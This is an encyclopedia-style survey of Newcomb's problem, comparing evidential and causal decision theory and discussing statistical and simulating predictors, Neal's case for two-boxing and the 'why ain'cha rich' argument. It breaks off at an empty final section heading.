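# Newcomb's problem and other predictor cases: choosing when the choice has already been foreseen or fixed

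## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of valuing a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants. An agent picks between two options after somebody else has predicted the pick and set the prizes accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He remarked that people divide almost evenly over the answer. When Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in his magazine column in 1973, readers who wrote in favored taking one box by five to two. Philosophers have not reached a consensus either, after fifty-seven years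 of debate by Neal's count in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026).

The puzzle has lasted because two theories of rational choice give different answers to it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act they expect to bring about the best results. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, since most acts that would be good news are good news because of what they cause.

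### The boxes and the Predictor

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents of whatever is taken. A Predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and has excellent reason to think the forecast is correct, but does not know what the forecast was.

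| | Forecast: one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast: two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|--|--|--|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal points out that Nozick ruled out backward causation, so taking one box cannot cause the money to have been put there. Nozick also stipulated that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random, say by tossing a coin. Neal finds this rule unmotivated but adds that it rarely matters, because the usual arguments leave people firmly preferring one option or the other.

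### Dominance against expected value

The case for two-boxing rests on the dominance principle. One act dominates another if it cannot leave the agent worse off and may leave the agent better off. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, adds that dominance is a sound reason for choosing provided that the choice makes no difference to the factors that settle the payoff. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, and the agent's choice cannot change whether the million is in the box.

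Without the proviso, reasoning by dominance can lead to bad choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so by dominance she should not study. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes, so she may not hold the result fixed while comparing the two acts. In Newcomb's problem the agent apparently can hold the contents of the box fixed, since the Predictor has already filled it or left it empty.

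The case for one-boxing rests on what the agent should expect to receive. Someone who trusts the Predictor should be nearly certain of getting a million if they take one box and a thousand if they take both. One-boxing therefore has a far higher expected value when each payoff is weighted by its probability given the act. Dominance and maximising expected value were both standard principles in 1969, and Nozick discovered that they conflict in this problem.

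### News value

Showing exactly where the two ways of valuing a choice conflict requires some notation. A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. As Titelbaum works out in *Decision Theory*, a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value in dollars equal to the agent's credence in that proposition. If the agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain, the rain ticket is worth 70 cents.

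The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the credence that both hold divided by the credence in the act: P(S & A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. Put another way, it is the share of the A-possibilities in which S is also true. The news value of an act is then

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × v(A & S)

Here A is the act, and S ranges over states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. P is the agent's credence, v(A & S) is how much the agent values the outcome of doing A when S obtains, and Σ sums the results over all the states. In Newcomb's problem the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", and v is the number of dollars, assuming the agent values money in proportion to its amount. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a general decision theory on V in 1965. The label "news value" fits because V measures how welcome it would be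 to learn that one had done A. EDT recommends the act with the highest V.

Suppose the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then, as Price calculates:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

That is an enormous gap, and it might suggest that the whole puzzle depends on an almost infallible Predictor. It doesn't. Write R for the Predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has a news value of 1,000,000 × R. Two-boxing guarantees $1,000 and adds a million whenever the Predictor errs, for a news value of 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R). One-boxing comes out ahead when

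1,000,000 × R > 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. At R = 0.5005, each act has a news value of $500,500. A Predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to make EDT recommend one-boxing, because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the prize in the transparent box. A smaller ratio raises the threshold only slightly. Neal notes that if the opaque prize were only ten times the visible one, any accuracy above 0.55 would be enough.

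Nozick would have resisted this use of the arithmetic. He presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he thought it crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal, who is also a two-boxer, disagrees and thinks many people would still one-box at 0.6. Whatever people would do, the news values at 0.6 are $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing, so someone who accepts EDT at 99 per cent has no reason within the theory to drop it at 60 per cent.

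For EDT and CDT to conflict, the forecast must be likely to be right conditional on each act, including the one that hardly anybody performs; high overall accuracy is not enough. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates this with a recollection of Robert Stalnaker's. When Stalnaker, later one of the founders of CDT, first met the problem, he saw no mystery in a Predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. He thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so the Predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody. Such a Predictor is wrong about every one-boxer. The probability that the box is full, given one-boxing, is then zero, so one-boxing has a news value of zero, two-boxing has a news value of $1,000, and the two theories agree.

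### Causal utility

CDT began with a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, in which Stalnaker proposed replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of conditionals. EDT uses the probability that the forecast was one-boxing, given that the agent one-boxes. Stalnaker instead used the probability that if the agent were to one-box, the forecast would have been one-boxing. Because the act does not cause the forecast, this conditional is exactly as probable as the forecast itself. This holds for either act. Stalnaker (1980) grants that if a two-boxer had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet on finding the million. He denies that this is a reason for regret, since acting differently would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". He also saw that the same formula handles cases in which an act is partly a cause of some state and partly a mere sign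 of it, even when the causal influence and the evidence point in opposite directions.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* sets out their version, in which a state counts as causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain under one act exactly when it would obtain under the other. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent in this sense.

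The formula can fail when outcomes are chancy. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. An agent who takes it loses either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed had the agent taken the bet. Then "if I took the bet I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the weighted sum is zero, and the formula ranks an obviously foolish bet equal to declining it.

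Lewis's version avoids this by working with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what the agent does. Lewis built each one out of conditionals, one for every available act, and let the conditionals specify objective chances where outcomes are chancy. (An objective chance is the probability that belongs to a process itself, such as one half for a fair coin, whatever anyone believes.) Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true, and the agent is usually unsure which. Causal utility is

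U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses, P(K) is the agent's credence in each, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is how things stand. CDT recommends the act with the highest U.

We can apply the formula to the exam, where the act does influence the outcome. Suppose passing is worth 100 units of utility to the student and studying lowers her utility by 10. She gives credence 0.3 to the hypothesis that she would pass whether or not she studied, 0.5 to the hypothesis that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that she would fail regardless. Studying then has a causal utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should study. The faulty dominance argument left out the hypothesis that she would pass only if she studied.

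In Newcomb's problem there is no middle hypothesis to leave out. Either the box is full, in which case one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, or it is empty, in which case they would yield nothing and $1,000. Let c be the agent's credence that it is full. Then

U(one-boxing) = c × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever c is. If the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is full, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. The difference stays the same even if c shifts during deliberation. Leaning towards one-boxing may be evidence of a favourable forecast and so raise c, but a higher c raises both utilities by the same amount.

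### Why the credences are unconditional

Lewis insisted that the weights in U be the agent's unconditional credences in the dependency hypotheses. If P(K | A) replaces P(K), the formula becomes V, as follows from the definitions that Gallow lays out. EDT and CDT can therefore share the same hypotheses, credences and values for outcomes. They differ only over whether agents weighing an act should first revise their credences as if they had learned that they would perform it.

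Lewis refuses the revision because the agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis already covers everything the agent's acts can influence, and how they influence it, so the agent can at most find evidence about which one holds. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published 1981) describes valuing an act for providing such evidence as a policy of "managing the news" about matters beyond one's control. In the exam case, the two theories agree so long as the student's decision to study gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true. When an act does give such evidence, V and U can differ, though whether they then rank the acts differently depends on the payoffs.

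Fusco illustrates the two ways of entertaining an act with an everyday example. Suppose someone does not know how rich they are. If they learn that they own a Rolex rather than a Timex, they should become more confident that they are rich, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But if they ask what would happen if they went and got a Rolex, they should conclude that they would be somewhat poorer, because Rolexes are expensive. Suppose, using made-up figures, that their credence in being rich starts at 0.2, and that half of rich people and 2 per cent of everyone else own a Rolex. Learning that they own one raises the credence to about 0.86, while supposing that they were to buy one leaves it at 0.2 or slightly lower.

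The kind of supposing that CDT requires is subjunctive supposition: supposing that an act were done while holding fixed what it would not affect. Its formal version, imaging, obeys a constraint that Fusco singles out. If the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of every available act, then imaging on an act leaves the credence in that state where it was. Conditional probability obeys no such constraint. Take an agent who is undecided, with credence one half in each act, and who faces a Predictor with 99 per cent accuracy. There are four possibilities:

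| Possibility | Credence at the start | After learning "I two-boxed" | On the supposition "were I to two-box" |
|--|--|--|--|
| One-boxing, box full | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One-boxing, box empty | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing, box full | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-boxing, box empty | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Learning that the agent two-boxes eliminates the one-boxing possibilities and scales up the rest, so nearly all the credence falls on the box being empty. Imaging instead moves the credence of each one-boxing possibility to the two-boxing possibility with the same box contents, so the credence that the box is full stays at one half. For two-boxing, multiplying the third column by the payoffs gives a news value of $11,000, and multiplying the fourth gives a causal utility of $501,000, against $500,000 for one-boxing.

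According to Lewis, one-boxers find "if I take one box I will be a millionaire" decisive, while two-boxers are moved by the thought that if they took only one box they would be a thousand dollars poorer than if they took both. An agent can accept both sentences, which is a large part of why it is so hard to argue anyone out of either position. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, treats EDT and CDT as sharing one account of value but disagreeing about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act. He proves a theorem linking an agent's preferences to probabilities and values, which can serve as a foundation for either theory depending on the kind of supposition used. If that is right, the dispute has to be settled by arguments about supposition, because further work on the notion of value will not decide it.

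### What makes a case a Newcomb problem

The conflict arises only when the choice is evidence about the forecast but does not cause it. Without the evidence, V would not rank one-boxing above two-boxing, and if the choice did cause the forecast, the dominance argument would fail just as the student's did. Leslie (1991) remarks that the paradox would vanish if the agent knew that one-boxing caused the earlier forecast through backward causation, with the million then following from the forecast in the ordinary way.

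The act must also remain evidence of the forecast given everything else the agent knows. Neal explicitly requires that the agent's profession, mood and first inclinations not alter the credence that the forecast is correct given the act. An agent who can work out the Predictor's forecast from biography alone is in effect looking into a transparent box, and many defenders of EDT agree with defenders of CDT that one should then take both boxes.

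Newcomb's problem doesn't require a perfect predictor, and it's unclear how much perfect accuracy would change. Some philosophers hold that if the forecast is certain to be right, the agent faces a choice between a million and a thousand, and should take the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a one-boxer who is certain of the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. That is correct if we hold the forecast fixed, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that an agent should hold fixed a forecast that is certain to match the choice.

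Nozick's story leaves open why the choice matches the earlier fact. The Predictor may rely on statistics about which sorts of people take one box, or may simulate the agent and observe what the simulation does. The choice could itself produce the earlier fact through backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one, although Nozick ruled this out. In some related cases the agent has foreknowledge, meaning a belief about the future that is itself an effect of the future event. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, so what the agent does matches how the world was long before, even without a Predictor. Finally, the Predictor and the agent may run the same decision procedure, one to make the forecast and the other to make the choice. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes logical decision theories, on which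 an agent in this situation should decide as though choosing the procedure's output.

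## How a predictor could come to be right

Nozick gave his Predictor an excellent record but did not explain how it made its predictions. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977) concludes that no conceivable situation has all the features that readers naturally take the story to have. Mackie thought the case was "of a kind that simply cannot occur". The blogger thiagovscoelho's *against newcomb* (2025) uses that sentence as a motto and advises anyone who thinks they are facing Newcomb's problem to think again.

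Neal reports that José Luis Bermúdez, writing in 2018, was less sure that Mackie had covered every possibility, but saw little point in inventing ever stranger explanations of the Predictor's powers. Bermúdez examined real-life situations that others had proposed as Newcomb problems and concluded that none qualified. He then challenged others to describe such a problem in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. The challenge is fair, because the calculation in favour of one-boxing starts from a high credence that the box is full given one-boxing, and if no sensible agent could hold that credence, the calculation applies to nobody.

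### Two readings of one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, object that the story fits two different probability structures. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take just the one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

Wolpert and Benford describe two ways to model the game. In the first, the agent sets the probability of one-boxing, and the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice. Fearful, their name for an agent who sees the game this way, one-boxes. In the second, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the agent sets a probability of one-boxing that is the same whichever forecast the Predictor made. They call this agent Realist, and Realist two-boxes.

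An agent cannot play both games at once. Suppose the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about either choice, and the agent one-boxes with probability one half. Then the agent one-boxes 99 per cent of the time when the Predictor has forecast one-boxing, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. Realist needs those two figures to be equal. With this Predictor, Realist's choice can be independent of the forecast only if Realist is certain to choose one act. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. They think the paradox disappears once the problem specifies which game the agent is playing.

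Neal replies that Realist's game is not a version of Newcomb's problem, because a forecast that is independent of the choice shows no skill. Two-boxers don't need that independence, since they can accept every probability in Fearful's game and still weight the payoffs by unconditional credences, as Lewis does. Wolpert and Benford are proud of doing without causation, but CDT relies on it, so their proof works against Realist but not against causal decision theorists.

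### A Predictor that uses statistics

Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by first listing what a valid case requires. The participants are human beings, and the Predictor is part of the physical world. It examines each participant in one room, perhaps measuring their head or looking up their school grades, and then fills the boxes, whose contents stay fixed. The participant moves to a second room with pencil, paper and plenty of time to think. They need this time because thinking done before the forecast could influence the forecast. One proposal is to predict the choice from brain activity about 400 milliseconds before the participant becomes aware of choosing, but Neal calls such a short gap between forecast and choice ridiculous.

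The Predictor must also be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and participants must have good evidence of that accuracy. Participants care only about their own winnings from a single round. They can't all be perfectly rational, because then they would all make the same choice and the Predictor would have no differences to predict. Neal's rule against relevant private knowledge, such as knowing that one has a profession or mood that makes one choice more likely, only has to hold approximately.

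None of this calls for new technology. People in different groups differ in almost everything, from their fondness for popcorn to their skill at backgammon, and it would be a strange coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they one-box. So the Predictor sorts people into categories by, say, birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Let w be a category's share of the population, q the proportion of its members who one-box, and p the probability with which the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. Summing over the categories,

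accuracy about one-boxers = Σ pqw / Σ qw

accuracy about two-boxers = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ (1 − q)w

Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent one-box, and the rest to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the Predictor simply forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73.3 per cent of one-boxers and 89.4 per cent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal it has to randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everybody in the small category and for 13.9 per cent of the large one. Neal works through this case and two others:

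| Share of population in each category | Proportion who one-box | How often the Predictor forecasts one-boxing | Best equal accuracy |
|--|--|--|--|
| 80%, 20% | 5%, 55% | 13.9%, 100% | 0.770 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 80%, 10%, 70% | 100%, 0%, 63.3% | 0.707 |
| 10%, 90% | 40%, 0% | 94.12%, 0% | 0.9412 |

All three are far above the 0.5005 at which EDT begins to recommend one-boxing.

The Predictor still has to learn how often people in each category one-box. It can't rely on asking them, because people often act differently when the money is real. Neal's Predictor instead recruits a sample, uses faked evidence to convince them that they face a Predictor of a certain accuracy, and observes their choices. If it could not have predicted those choices that accurately, it tells a fresh sample a lower figure, and repeats the process until the accuracy it claims matches the accuracy it can achieve. Later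 participants then have good evidence for their belief about the Predictor's accuracy, and the belief is true. Neal admits that the figure might conceivably fall to 0.5, but sees little reason to expect it.

A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky gives some support to the idea that people's earlier answers can predict their choice. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

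### What a participant may know

Newcomb's problem no longer works if the chooser knows too much about the predictor's method. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, imagine a game show with an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time. A philosophy student takes both boxes and wins only $1,000. Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing, and their story partly makes fun of the two-boxer, but Neal points out that the student can work out the forecast before she chooses. Her classmates have just scoffed at a one-boxer, so she knows how philosophy students choose and what Cassandra must have forecast, and her own choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

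If a participant doesn't know their own category, however, their credence that the forecast is right will equal the Predictor's accuracy, even if they know the size of every category, how often its members one-box, and how the Predictor treats it. Participants would probably know their height and birthplace, but they might well not know their brain volume or whether they carry a particular gene variant.

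People who do know their category can still face a Newcomb problem if they have little idea how its members choose. If there are two categories of equal size, the Predictor's accuracy is 0.7, and a participant is equally ignorant about both categories, their credence that the prediction is correct stays at 0.7. If the categories instead hold 80 and 20 per cent of the population, Neal calculates a credence of about 0.717 for a member of the larger category and 0.631 for a member of the smaller.

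Firm opinions about one's own category cause a bigger problem for Neal's conditions. In his most lopsided example, a participant should have credence 0.769 that the forecast is right given one-boxing, but only 0.287 given two-boxing. Neal counts this as a failure of his conditions. Yet EDT and CDT still disagree, because EDT favours one-boxing whenever the average of the two credences exceeds 0.5005, and here it is 0.528. The news value of one-boxing is $769,000, and that of two-boxing is $714,000. Neal's condition is therefore stricter than necessary for the theories to conflict, which makes Bermúdez's challenge somewhat easier to meet.

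Private knowledge is the greater threat, because someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing while deliberating may well doubt that a Predictor with only demographic data foresaw it. The Predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that odd traits are common within them. Neal grants that whether real participants would end up with suitable credences is an empirical question, but he needs only a case that we can easily imagine without magic, which he provides.

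### One prediction for everybody

Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem is simpler still. The Predictor makes the same forecast for every participant, filling the box for everybody if most people in the population would one-box, and for nobody otherwise. Participants learn that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

Suppose R is 0.8, and a participant who considers both possibilities equally likely also regards themselves as typical. If they one-box, their credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes

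(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, two-boxing gives them credence 0.8 that the box is empty. One-boxing then has a news value of $800,000 and two-boxing a news value of $201,000, just as if a Predictor with accuracy 0.8 had studied them personally. But the box is either full for everybody or empty for everybody, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, even though the two-boxers expected the box to be empty and the one-boxers expected it to be full.

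The participant will have these credences only if they think of themselves as typical, and there is no secret category to help bring that about. Neal suggests recruiting from a population nobody has opinions about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

The impersonal case is awkward for EDT because someone who one-boxes in it gives up $1,000 to get good news about how other people choose. A committed defender of EDT can accept that, but it is much harder to feel that the participant's choice is somehow responsible for the money.

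### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal wants to apply that judgement to the personal case. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. Only some of these differences influence how people approach Newcomb's problem. The Predictor reaches an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant about to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty but can't say why. Neal argues that whichever chain of causes links their choice to the forecast, they would see that they should take both boxes if they knew the whole chain. He concludes that they should take both even without knowing which chain is the real one.

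He suspects that people resist because the possible chains are so many and so obscure. Shafir and Tversky found that some people make one choice when they don't know what another player will do, but would make a different choice if they knew, whatever the other player did. They called this quasi-magical thinking.

Neal's inference is not a proof, for a reason that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, had already given in 2014 against a similar argument. Learning the causes changes the problem, because the participant's choice then stops being evidence about the box. Even if two-boxing is right for someone who knows the causes, it doesn't follow that it is right for someone who doesn't, unless we assume that evidence without causal influence is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

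The figures are more persuasive, especially in the last row of the table. All the one-boxers there belong to the small category, where the Predictor fills the box 94.12 per cent of the time whether people take one box or two. One-boxers in that category receive $941,200 on average and two-boxers $942,200. In the large category everybody two-boxes and receives $1,000. One-boxers do better overall only because they all come from the category that the Predictor favours, and nobody joins that category by giving up $1,000. Someone who still one-boxes after seeing this must be willing to pay for evidence about which category they are in.

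### An agent who may be the simulation

Statistics of this kind will fail for people whose choice depends on something small, such as whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks a Predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to reach an accuracy like 0.9999. He made the same argument twenty years earlier in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006), where he said it was up to anyone with another method in mind to explain what it might be.

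If functionalism is true, having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. A good enough simulation of the participant would then be conscious and have thoughts like the participant's, so an agent facing the two boxes could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one. Scott Aaronson remarks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that if the agent is the simulation, their decision has an ordinary causal effect on what the Predictor does.

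Let s be the agent's credence that they are the simulation, and suppose that either way they want the real participant to have the money. If they are the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real box. If they are real, one-boxing forfeits $1,000. So

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

The difference is positive when s is greater than 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001. At s = 0.5 it is $499,500. Neal obtains the same figure, as do Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* When the difference is positive, CDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. This undermines a common argument for EDT, that one-boxing seems obviously right when the Predictor is almost infallible. If a Predictor could be that accurate only by using simulation, a causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxing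 is right in that case.

A predictor's accuracy alone does not reveal its method, however. Neal's 2006 paper describes a Predictor that simulates participants very well but has a careless assistant, who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. Suppose the assistant's mistakes lower the accuracy to 0.77, the same as in the first statistical example. A simulated agent who one-boxes raises the chance of a full box from 0.23 to 0.77, which is worth $540,000. With s at one half, CDT favours one-boxing by $269,500, whereas with the statistical Predictor it favours two-boxing by $1,000. EDT assigns the acts the same news values in the statistical case as an outside observer would calculate for the careless assistant, and gives no reason to distinguish between the two cases.

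Cooper and colleagues consider a Predictor that tosses a coin, then simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. One method gives the agent a 1/4 probability of being the simulation, because facing the boxes tells the agent nothing about the coin. Another gives 1/3, because tails produces two deliberating agents and heads only one. Philosophers disagree about which method is correct, but the disagreement hardly matters here because both answers are hundreds of times larger than 0.001.

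Cooper and colleagues also ask whether an agent should identify with a prediction that involves no literal simulation, because the prediction will match whatever the agent does. If so, a causal decision theorist might one-box far more often than Neal allows. But it is hard to see how an agent who is deliberating could suspect that they are an entry in a table of one-boxing rates, since a table does not deliberate. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing without requiring the agent to suspect this, because it treats the agent as settling both the choice and the prediction.

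### Several unreliable simulations

A Predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run three simulations, each with some random variation, and follow the majority. Suppose the real participant and all three simulated ones decide at random, one-boxing with probability p. The box is full with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the real participant receives on average

$1,000,000 × (3p²(1 − p) + p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p)

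Neal finds that this is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it comes to $1,000,000.08. Random choice beats certain one-boxing by eight cents.

The gain is tiny, but the reason for it is instructive. An agent in this situation has a chance of 3/4 of being one of the simulations, and a simulation's vote matters only if the other two are split. Hence

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

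If all the others are certain to one-box, no single vote can change the majority, and two-boxing gains an expected $250 for an agent who has one chance in four of being real. One-boxing and two-boxing are equally good at the same p of about 0.99983, and an agent whose p differs slightly from this value has reason to return to it. Neal concludes that we should not treat the real and simulated participants as one person making one choice.

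The formula also has a worse solution. If all the others are certain to two-box, a single vote again makes no difference, so CDT tells each of them to two-box and the real participant leaves with $1,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of problems, CDT permits the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, given suitable beliefs about who the agent is. As here, though, CDT may also permit worse policies. In some cases where the prediction jumps abruptly as the agent's probabilities change, no reasonable set of such beliefs makes CDT permit the preferred policy.

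### Consciousness and concern

The argument from simulation assumes that a simulated participant would be conscious. Someone who is certain that it would not be conscious knows that they are real, and Neal says they should then treat the simulation like any other statistical method. But only someone nearly certain of this can ignore the argument. An agent who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulation is conscious, and who divides that chance equally between being real and being simulated, has s = 0.005, which is five times the threshold.

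The low threshold is also a problem for Neal's statistical cases. By the same division, a participant with as little as 0.3 per cent credence that the Predictor secretly uses conscious simulations should one-box under CDT. Neal avoids this result by assuming that participants know which kind of method they face. His argument for two-boxing depends on that assumption more heavily than the ordinary-looking set-up suggests.

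Physics may rule out the simulation. Quantum theory forbids copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy of a brain would reproduce its choices, though Neal suspects it would not for some people. A program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy and rerun, but Neal treats artificial participants as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings.

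The other assumption is that the simulated participant cares what the real one receives. If it doesn't, only the possibility of being real matters, and CDT recommends two-boxing as before. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in an agent who can never rule out being the real participant. In the 2006 paper he notes that the difficulty disappears if the agent meant to give the money to charity all along. Even slight concern is enough. If s is one half, a dollar for the real participant need only be worth more than a tenth of a cent to the simulated one.

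This may no longer be Newcomb's problem, because Nozick's agent knows that the Predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, while an agent who may be the simulation doesn't know this. Neal is content whether or not it counts as Newcomb's problem. If the agent must know this, he thinks Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor is impossible, much as Mackie said.

### Choices made before the prediction

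Wolfgang Spohn defends one-boxing by placing the decision before the prediction. In his 2012 account, which Viger and colleagues discuss, a rational participant has in effect already decided by the time the predictor examines them. That decision causes both the prediction and the later act of taking one box. Spohn concedes that it "sounds strange" to say that someone has decided a question they have never thought about.

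Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating a decision as a process that stretches from the interview to the final act. They compare it to a golf swing, in which the follow-through can't affect the ball's flight because the ball has already left the club. Yet a golfer who plans to stop at the moment of contact will hit the ball badly, because the body performs the swing as a unit. Similarly, they argue, a rational person's states of mind cohere over time, and the only reliable way to get the million into the box is to be someone who will follow through and take only that box. They therefore deny that a successful one-boxer would have won an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, because choosing differently would have required a different earlier psychology, which Cassandra would have noticed. They agree that if a friend whom Cassandra had never interviewed took the participant's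 place at the last minute, the friend should take both boxes.

Neal objects that people can reconsider. Someone may enter the deliberation room with one view, think it over, and leave with the opposite one, and it seems wrong to say that they had really made the later choice all along. Viger and colleagues allow for changes of mind, but reply that a late switch to two-boxing also has telltale signs, which Cassandra picks up at the interview.

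That reply explains how she can be right, but it doesn't make the last step of the process a cause of the first. Viger and colleagues themselves say that the final choice doesn't put the money in the box, but reveals what sort of person the participant is. Neal's statistical Predictor also relies on a common cause of the choice and the forecast, and he takes that as a reason to two-box. The golf analogy works because a golfer can't freely alter the follow-through while keeping the first half of the swing fixed. A participant who can still choose either option after the boxes are filled is unlike the golfer, and one who can't has nothing left to decide. But if someone hears about the game before the interview and can resolve to one-box and stick to it, making that resolution then may cause a favourable forecast, and CDT recommends it.

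## The argument from who ends up richer

However the Predictor arrives at its forecasts, one-boxers mostly go home with a million dollars and two-boxers mostly with a thousand. Both sides know this before they choose. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version of it in steps, which run roughly as follows:

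1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box. If the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Both sides accept these averages but disagree about whether they are any evidence of who chose well.

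Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), warns against completing the argument with the principle that a rational agent maximises expected return. An act's expected return in this sense is the same as its news value V, so the principle assumes EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives them rational advice.

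### Riches reserved for the irrational

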